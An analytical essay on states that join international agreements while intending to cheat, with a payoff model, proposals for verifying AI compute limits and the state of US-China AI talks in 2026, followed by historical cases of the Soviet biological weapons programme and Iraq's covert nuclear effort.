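# States that join international AI agreements without meaning to comply

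## What insincere accession is, and why it can pay

Insincere accession means joining an international agreement while already intending to break its central rule. The state signs and files its reports while running or planning a covert programme, which is forbidden activity that it hides from the other members. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran have all been accused of secret work forbidden by treaties they had joined. The evidence ranges from conclusive to disputed, and Iraq faced one accusation that was true and another, a decade later, that was false.

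The same thing could happen with artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit how powerful AI systems may become, and a state that joined one could gain a great deal by secretly continuing development while everyone else stopped. No AI agreement with inspections is in force as of December 2026, so the evidence on how insincere members behave comes from nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. For AI there are only estimates of how much computing power a member could hide.

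A state accedes insincerely if it does not intend to comply when it joins. This is narrower than cheating, because a state can join honestly and change course years later, for example because a neighbour arms or a new leader takes over. The two cases may look the same when inspectors find a hidden site, but dates help to tell them apart. Equipment orders and construction that began before the signature point to insincerity from the start. The difference matters for treaty design because strict terms of entry might expose or deter a state that plans to cheat, but they do nothing about one that joins sincerely and later changes its mind. Catching that kind of state requires monitoring that lasts as long as the agreement.

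Other states hedge, obeying the rules while keeping the means to do what the agreement forbids. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid members to enrich uranium for reactors, and an enrichment plant brings a country much closer to a bomb. A member of an AI agreement could likewise hold a large stock of declared chips and keep its engineers busy on permitted work, ready to resume forbidden work soon after withdrawing. Its rivals will dislike this, often with reason, but it breaks no rule, so members that want to stop it would need to change the rules.

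A government may also break a rule it wants to keep. It may lack the staff to account for its nuclear material, or it may not know what its own companies have bought. The latter could easily happen with AI chips, which private firms buy, rent out and resell. Help and time will fix these problems, but punishment will not. A state that joined intending to comply counts as a good-faith member, even if it is late, secretive or makes mistakes.

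A government's intentions are harder to establish than a person's, because the diplomats who negotiate a treaty may not know what their defence ministry is doing. The sensible test of sincerity is whether the people who had the power to stop the forbidden work meant to stop it.

### How verification works

Verification means checking what members have declared and looking for what they left out. It starts with a declaration, a member's own list of the sites, materials or chips that the agreement covers. Inspectors then visit the listed places, count what is there, take samples and install seals and cameras. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this work through a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards.

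An insincere member will usually keep its declared sites in good order, so it is harder to find the undeclared ones. To find them, inspectors rely on satellite images, trade records, defectors and tips from intelligence services. Suspicion can also lead to a visit to an undeclared or disputed site. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA itself asks the state for such a visit, called a special inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a visit, called a challenge inspection, which the treaty's inspectors then carry out.

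Inspectors mostly don't control what happens next. They report to a treaty body of member governments, which may adopt a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a member has broken its obligations. In the nuclear case, the IAEA's Board of Governors makes this decision and reports it to the UN Security Council. Governments then decide whether to respond, and how, with options ranging from cutting aid to sanctions to military force. They may doubt the evidence or have their own reasons to protect the accused state.

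A treaty body can miss a violation by judging a cheating state to be compliant, or raise a false alarm by judging a compliant state to be cheating. If it lowers its standard of proof to miss fewer violations, it will raise more false alarms on the same evidence. Reducing both errors requires better evidence. The quality of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is not. The following figures are invented. If 90% of cheating states and 60% of honest members file an incomplete first declaration, the ratio is 1.5, and an incomplete declaration should hardly change the body's judgment. If 20% of cheating states and 1% of honest members turn inspectors away from a building that draws as much electricity as a data centre, the ratio is 20, and such a refusal should carry substantial weight.

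### A payoff model

A small model helps explain why a state would join an agreement it means to break. B is the benefits of membership, such as technology, trade and prestige. V is the value of a covert programme, p is the chance that the other members detect it, and L is the loss if they do. V′ is the state's total payoff from staying outside and building openly. The numbers below are illustrative.

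| Course | Payoff | With p = 0.3 | With p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | B = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Join and cheat | B + V − pL = 4 + 6 − 15p | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay out and build openly | V′ = 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the chance of being caught is 0.3, joining and cheating yields 5.5, more than either complying or staying out. At 0.5 it yields only 2.5, and the state stays out rather than complying. Better inspection has therefore kept a cheat from joining without adding an honest member. The other members are still somewhat better off, because their rival is now openly outside the agreement.

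A secret programme is worth 6 and open building only 5, partly because states outside the agreement may face sanctions and export controls. Building openly also gives rivals cause to build, while a state that builds in secret gets ahead of rivals that have stopped.

This state complies only if membership is better than staying out (B greater than V′) and the expected penalty exceeds the value of the programme (pL greater than V, which here means p above 0.4). B does not appear in the second condition because a cheat collects the benefits of membership just as an honest member does. Better terms therefore attract both kinds of state, unless a cheat also loses those benefits when exposed, in which case L grows along with B. Making it worse to stay out has the same effect. If export controls lower V′ to 3, the state complies at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.3 it still joins and cheats. Pressure to join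 therefore works well only where detection is already good.

The cheating state suffers the loss L only if every stage of verification works, so p has to cover the whole chain. If inspectors find the hidden site with probability 0.6, the treaty body then votes for a finding with probability 0.7, and governments act on it with probability 0.7, p is about 0.3. So even with quite capable inspectors, this state is better off cheating if governments are hesitant to act. The state also relies on its own estimate of p, which may be too low.

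The timing of detection matters as much. In the model, the cheat gets all of V even when caught, which fits a programme that finishes before anyone notices. If exposure comes early enough to wipe out the programme's value, the payoff at p = 0.3 drops to 4 + (0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 15), or 3.7, and cheating becomes the worst of the three choices. Risk also accumulates, so cheating can be worthwhile for a quick programme but not for a slow one. If the cheat keeps all of V and the chance of discovery is 10% each year, a three-year programme has a total risk of 27% and cheating yields 5.9. Over five years, the risk rises to 41% and the yield falls to 3.9.

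### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

The highest-level AI diplomacy of 2026 has been between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each published its own text. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". In the passage reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it promises the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term AI and says the next round will be in November. Both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither passage limits any AI system or provides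 for inspections.

Expectations were modest from the start. In preparatory talks, the US had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of significant incidents, with greater transparency, but Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking and wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, the ministry's spokeswoman referred him to the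 department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*).

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would carry the dialogue forward and that the two sides would share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. Neither does the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).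 On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article on what the talks should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next dialogue for November. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent did report a commitment that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is closer to a rule that a state could accept insincerely. But neither side has described any way to check it, so p is close to zero, and a government's promise reveals very little about whether it will comply. Meanwhile, the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips on its own authority. It tightened those restrictions days before the summit, and the dispute over them was still open when the leaders parted (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,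 tech disputes linger*).

### Chips, FLOP and compute thresholds

Agreements with real limits would probably require counting chips. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP used to train a model is a rough measure of the scale of its training. A common yardstick for the hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP (a million billion) per second. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, a unit that inspectors could use to add up different makes of chip.

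A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement bans or monitors training. If a ban applied above 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100-equivalents running at half their top speed would reach the threshold in about 23 days, while sixteen would need about four years. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters therefore makes forbidden training very slow. With the larger cluster, inspectors would have only about three weeks to detect the training, whereas a nuclear weapons programme takes years. They would have a better chance of catching a cheating state earlier, while it was still gathering chips and building a site to house them.

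Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that limits on training compute are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, advanced training needs thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. But these thresholds limit only an input, and as training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a declared chip is training a new model or running an existing one for users (inference), because a member could cheat inside a declared data centre by passing off training as inference.

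### Two detailed proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI smarter than humans as a likely cause of human extinction, published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, under a coalition that the United States and China would lead through an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, which fits poorly with China's wish to put the United Nations at the centre. The draft suggests banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members could not keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost around $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge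 inspections to find existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these could make the thresholds obsolete. Export controls would fall mainly on states outside the agreement, which in the payoff model lowers V′ and so attracts both honest and insincere members. The draft provides for diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against violators, and then for measures to disrupt the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues thought the plan technically sufficient for the AI of 2025, but they warned that technical advances would weaken it and acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

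Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), would make all AI research public, whereas the earlier draft would outlaw much of it. The aim is for dozens of companies in several countries to catch up with the leaders and for every government to see what the others are doing. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend the plan but say they do not expect governments to carry it out. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. Under this deal, a member that merely kept its AI research secret would already be cheating. Openness could make a covert programme more or less valuable. A secret project would have less of a lead to win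 if its rivals were close behind, but its staff could read everything the others publish and share nothing in return.

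## The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons for all its members, but it has no inspectors. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 governments had ratified it, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 22. AMPEID's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* notes that these three also became the treaty's depositaries, the governments that receive other states' papers when they join. The Soviet Union was a depositary while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

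Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains that this left a duty to consult and a right to complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there. The chance of detection therefore depended on foreign intelligence services, and any penalty on what the accusers were willing to do by themselves.

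The deletion is only a weak early sign of bad faith. Moscow did not accept on-site inspection in any arms control agreement before 1986 (Leitenberg 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*), so it would probably have refused inspectors in 1972 whether or not it planned to cheat. The United States also agreed to do without inspectors, and it was destroying its own biological weapons at the time.

### A programme that began before the signature

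The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was stagnating and some officers wanted to end it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes its revival to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), argued that new genetic engineering techniques would produce better weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological work, supported him.

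Zilinskas dates the decision to expand the programme to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg places it at the very end of 1971, just over three months before the signing, when the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. A further decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. It made a convincing cover because the country already had a large industry producing drugs and food supplements from microbes. In his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, dates the build-up from Moscow's endorsement of the treaty in 1972. Even on his later date, the leadership had committed to the programme well before the treaty took effect. The historical record offers no clearer case of insincere accession, because the leaders had the power to stop the programme and had just ordered its expansion.

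The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 worked for the Ministry of Defence, and about 10,000 developed crop and livestock diseases for the Ministry of Agriculture. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants ready for wartime production. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents. The pathogens it developed as weapons included those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its scientists had also engineered antibiotic-resistant strains, though the stockpiles still consisted of unmodified ones.

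### Why Moscow joined

The records that would show why Moscow signed the convention remain classified, and the defectors and scientists who have talked did not have the clearance to know how the leadership decided. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish the programme's motive even after writing a 900-page history of it. Much of the surviving testimony also concerns why Moscow built the weapons rather than why it signed. Former weapons scientists, for instance, told the two historians that Ovchinnikov cared little for weapons and used them to get money for Soviet biology, which may well be true but doesn't explain the decision to sign.

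Until early 1971 Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March they suddenly submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. It was very similar to the British text that Washington supported, according to the State Department's *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a memorandum of that day. The change came as relations with the West were improving, which offers a clue to the Soviet motive. Zilinskas quotes the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, as reportedly telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country had to go along with the capitalists for a while: "We need their credits, their agriculture ...". Brezhnev reportedly added that the military programmes would continue. The remark fits a state that joins for the benefits while intending to cheat, but it concerned relations with the West in general and did not mention the treaty.

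The evidence that prestige was a motive comes from other decades. When a Soviet marshal boasted in 1938 that his country was ready to use germ weapons, the civilian leaders were dismayed, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. In 1990 the Soviet foreign minister told the Americans that his state's "credibility and prestige" were at stake in the dispute over compliance. The concern evidently lasted, and it probably had some influence in 1972.

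Moscow may also have wanted to restrain the United States. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but a later president could have reversed that decision, and a treaty made that harder. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners wanted weapons that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against. A rival that had given up such weapons would have been easier to surprise. This motive is an inference from Soviet interests, and Zilinskas does not include it among the six factors he thinks lay behind the programme.

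As for cover, he observes that successful secrecy let Moscow appear to comply. Membership certainly provided cover, but it is less clear that Moscow joined to get it, since a state outside the treaty could have kept the same secret without breaking any promise.

There is more testimony that the Soviets believed the Americans were cheating too. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on this point had heard at briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the US Army had added to this suspicion after Nixon's renunciation by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. They stopped only in mid-1971.

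Leitenberg doubts that this deception influenced the decision. His interviews with former officials suggested that it did not, and Soviet intelligence never located an American programme. The Central Committee papers he saw do not mention the operation, but they are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992. Zilinskas thinks the intelligence chiefs knew that the American programme had ended but may not have told the military and civilian decision-makers. Many scientists and officers therefore probably believed that the programme continued, but it is doubtful that the top leaders did. Leaders who believed it would still have joined the convention without meaning to comply. Inspections on both sides might have reassured them, but would not have satisfied leaders who wanted a secret advantage.

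### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

For years outsiders had little evidence about Soviet work on biological weapons. In 1963, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union had research that could support a full weapons programme, but they had too little evidence to judge whether it had one. A careful reader in the 1970s would have concluded only that the country was able to cheat on the convention.

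In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains declassified American reports that show how US intelligence changed its assessment. At first the CIA found too little evidence to blame illegal weapons. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The Soviet defence minister had also visited. In 1980 the CIA called its evidence "circumstantial" but "compelling".

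Soviet officials replied that people had eaten tainted meat. This could have been true, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human deaths. The officials also kept foreign investigators out, but an innocent Soviet government might have done the same, because Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area already closed to foreigners.

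By 1980 an analyst could reasonably have concluded that Compound 19 had probably released anthrax and that Moscow was hiding it. It was harder to tell whether Moscow had broken the convention, which allows laboratories to keep small amounts of anthrax for defensive research. The answer depended on how much had escaped. American agencies estimated that kilograms had escaped, which would point to weapons production, but no outsider could measure the amount.

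Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not persuaded by it. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States, and called the meat explanation "completely plausible". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. An appeal printed with Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* accused American officials of failing to confront contrary evidence and urged both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

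Meselson was wrong about the cause, though some of his doubts were sound. The American analysts wrongly thought that inhaled anthrax killed soon after exposure, so to explain deaths spread over nearly two months they assumed that some victims had later eaten infected meat. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. Meselson's larger mistake was to give so much weight to autopsy data supplied by the accused government before anyone independent could visit the city.

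### Yellow rain

During the same years the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with poisons made from fungi, later known as "yellow rain". According to a CIA-led estimate of February 1982, Soviet involvement of this kind best explained all the evidence, and the attacks had killed thousands of people in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam since at least 1976. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly repeated the charge, alongside the one about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton write that the yellow rain accusations eventually proved unsubstantiated, partly because of investigations that Meselson took part in.

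The failure of the yellow rain charge probably made him more sceptical of the Sverdlovsk charge, which came from the same agencies. Some loss of trust was reasonable, but the two charges rested on different evidence, and what investigators learned about Laos could not explain the trucks around Compound 19. A careful analyst in 1986 would have considered yellow rain unproven and still thought an accident at Sverdlovsk more likely than not.

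### A defector and a private protest

At a conference of the treaty's members in 1986, the Soviet ambassador denied that his country had biological weapons or did research to produce them. The members also agreed to exchange information about their laboratories. In October 1987 the Soviet Union declared five military sites, including the one at Sverdlovsk, but none of Biopreparat's nominally civilian institutes.

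In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, and he described the organisation's size and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. His account was close to decisive for the British and American governments, which could question him, because he had run part of the programme and could explain why the earlier evidence had been so patchy. The public knew none of this, so an outside analyst still had only the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Soviet denials and the annual American charges of non-compliance that had begun in 1984. In August 1990 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published an article blaming the outbreak on the military.

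Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and telling it that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before, and the ministry withdrew the wording within a day. Officials kept lying partly to stay consistent with an earlier lie.

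On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest about the Soviet biological weapons programme. (Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March.) On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear, whereas Smithson writes that he approved a billion-dollar plan for new agents in 1987. After the protest, Gorbachev continued to deny that the programme existed.

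That August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met the US secretary of state, James Baker. Shevardnadze's surviving talking points, under the heading *Biological weapons*, include the statement "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named. A government with nothing to hide might make such an offer, but so might one that expected to clean up first or control what visitors saw, so the offer's value depended on what happened during the visits. When British and American experts toured some of the sites in January 1991, they left more convinced than before that a huge weapons programme existed.

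By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They had other business with Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and his hold on power was weakening. Western governments had detected the violation, but their private complaints did the Soviet government very little harm.

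### Yeltsin's admission and the stalled inspections

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded "a lag in implementing" the treaty, and in February he told President Bush that the American accusations were correct. Yeltsin had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the epidemic, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for it. He had political reasons to discredit the old regime, so independent confirmation was still valuable.

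Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and returned in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Meselson now accepted that anthrax had escaped from the facility, but he estimated the release at no more than a gram, an amount small enough to have come from defensive research. American weapons experts rejected that figure, and Alibek, who defected in the autumn of 1992, said that the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

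By then the past violation was beyond serious doubt, but it was unclear whether the work had stopped. Yeltsin banned it by decree in April 1992. The Spectator (1993) revealed that the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that August to say they were still very concerned. They had more leverage than before because the US Senate had made aid for dismantling Russian weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms control agreements. In September the three governments signed a trilateral statement that provided for visits to each other's sites.

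Western inspectors who visited non-military sites found what they called a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". Russia agreed in principle to open its military laboratories in 1995, but the visits planned for that August did not take place, and the talks ended in 1996. Western conversion aid opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, where visitors could confirm that the work had become legitimate. After Vladimir Putin took power, Russia again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed in 2014, when Leitenberg testified that outsiders could not tell whether they continued weapons work. The contrast with the opened sites justifies suspicion of the closed ones, though it does not prove that they house weapons work today.

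### Dual-use buildings

The Soviet programme stayed hidden for so long partly because its facilities were dual-use, with equipment that could serve peaceful or military ends. Fermenters that grow anthrax can also make medicines, dairy products or beer. Smithson, who has visited 16 former Soviet weapons facilities, writes that such buildings have few external features that a satellite could detect, and that it is hardly easier to tell peaceful from military work inside them. Many Biopreparat plants also made drugs and veterinary products, so a visitor could have seen real civilian production and left convinced that the plant was peaceful. Inspectors would face a similar problem in telling training from inference in an AI data centre.

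Inspectors who interviewed the staff would not necessarily have uncovered the weapons programme, because an honest junior researcher could have given them a false answer. Most recruits thought they had taken ordinary jobs studying viruses or bacteria. Those who received the next level of clearance were told that the work was a defence against American weapons, and scientists learned that it was offensive only when they reached the third level.

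Whether a site made sense as the business it claimed to be was a better clue to its purpose. It helped to ask whether the site had far more capacity than its products needed, whether the military funded it, and why a drug institute forbade its scientists to talk to the laboratory next door. Inspectors need accounts, staff records and repeated access to answer such questions, and the convention provides none of these. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007) recounts how the convention's members negotiated a system of declarations and visits from 1994 until the United States ended the effort in July 2001. Many governments still believe that nobody can monitor a ban on biological weapons. Smithson disagrees, because UN inspectors with much wider powers exposed a biological weapons programme hidden among civilian plants in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

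## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and a false accusation in 2003

Before 1991, inspectors with ordinary powers visited Iraq's main nuclear site twice a year and missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War allowed later UN inspectors to go anywhere in the country, and they exposed its biological weapons. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq on the charge that it had forbidden weapons and was rebuilding the means to make more. The charge was false, and the governments that made it erred partly because they remembered the programme that inspectors had missed.

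### The treaty, the reactor and the air strike

Iraq has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, according to Thome (1992), a former IAEA safeguards official. It also took part in the agency's governing bodies. The Baath Party had seized power in 1968, with Saddam Hussein as deputy to the new leader.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, traces Iraq's first interest in nuclear weapons to the early 1970s, when some scientists at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad discussed the idea. Around 1973 Saddam told a group of scientists to explore the whole nuclear fuel cycle, which includes the steps that yield bomb material. Iraq asked France for a type of power reactor that drew suspicion because of its weapons potential, and asked Italy for a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. France instead supplied a complex of research reactors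 called Osirak, and Italy supplied laboratories. The IAEA inspected the reactors, so at this stage Iraq was keeping a weapons option open without breaking the rules.

Saddam took full power in 1979. Late that year the director of Tuwaitha told Iraq's scientific leaders that Saddam wanted the nuclear work to take a more "strategic" direction, which they understood to mean weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak. Saddam responded by giving the nuclear effort more money and hiding it better. In January 1982 Iraq reorganised its atomic energy commission around enriching uranium. Saddam told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence services.

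Historians disagree about how much of this began with the air strike. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Physics Today reported in 1992 that the Iraqis had given inspectors the same explanation, though it suited them to present the programme as a reaction to an attack. Gsponer, however, recalls in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to enrich uranium by the method it later used. He did not write a report on it until 1995, after inspectors had found the equipment, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a document from 1979 would be. But the order for a "strategic" direction also came before the bombing. Braut-Hegghammer concludes, in a passage that Carpenter and Grufman quote, that the attack's main effect was "a transformation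 and intensification" of Iraq's efforts, which implies that some effort was already under way. Most likely Iraq was exploring a weapon from 1979 and had an organised programme only after the strike.

According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the Osirak reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium, so it is weak evidence of Iraq's intentions. The equipment Iraq first requested from France and Italy is more suspicious.

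Even the earliest of these dates is several years after Iraq joined the treaty. Nobody has found an Iraqi weapons plan from 1969, whereas the Soviet leadership ordered an expansion of its biological programme within months of signing the convention. Iraq may have meant to cheat from early on, since the records from that period are thin and Saddam was already powerful. But on present evidence it hedged first and began cheating about a decade after it joined, and stricter terms of entry would probably have made no difference.

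### What the inspectors could not see

Before 1991, nuclear safeguards worked much like a financial audit. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha site to check that the material Iraq had declared was still there. They visited two research reactors, a small plant for making fuel and a few other declared facilities. They had no routine access to the other buildings on the site.

Some of those buildings housed Iraq's main enrichment project. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs a high concentration of the slightly lighter uranium-235. In electromagnetic isotope separation, operators give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them past powerful magnets. The magnets bend the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds land in different collectors. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq began this work at Tuwaitha in 1982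 and planned to repeat the process in stages until the uranium was 93% enriched. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It required less foreign help than centrifuges did, so Iraq made fewer purchases that others might notice. Iraqi scientists first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986, and Iraq later built production plants at two other sites.

Iraq's accounts of declared nuclear material never showed a shortage because Iraq never recorded the secret material in them. The IAEA later established, in conclusions published by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq had made the feed for its separators from its own ore on an industrial scale. An inspector who measured all the declared uranium correctly on every visit could still have missed the whole programme. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed some reason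 to suspect a particular place.

Israel first heard about Iraq's secret uranium enrichment in 1989. In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. By then Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. American bombing ended that effort in early 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait.

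### How inspectors found it

The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and trade sanctions would stay until the council was satisfied. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

Iraq's senior weapons scientists advised their government to admit everything, because they did not think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamel overruled them and decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew, as Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounted in a lecture at Oxford. According to FAS, Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that processed uranium ore, but left out the electromagnetic separation plants and the weapons development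 sites.

In the summer of 1991, inspectors used satellite images from member states to pick out an army barracks. The Iraqis obstructed the team, led by the American inspector David Kay, but it photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away large pieces of equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and gave Iraqi officials a chance to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They told him they had no such programme. On 7 July they admitted to enriching uranium by several methods but called the work peaceful. In September inspectors found documents on the weapons programme itself, and Iraqi officials tried to stop them from leaving the site with the papers.

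American officials called this behaviour "cheat and retreat". The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes the electromagnetic programme as the biggest shock of the inspections. Iraq tried hard to hide the rest. Iraqis melted equipment into ingots to disguise it, according to captions in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. At Rashdiya, workers stripped the centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt the building without detectable traces of enriched uranium.

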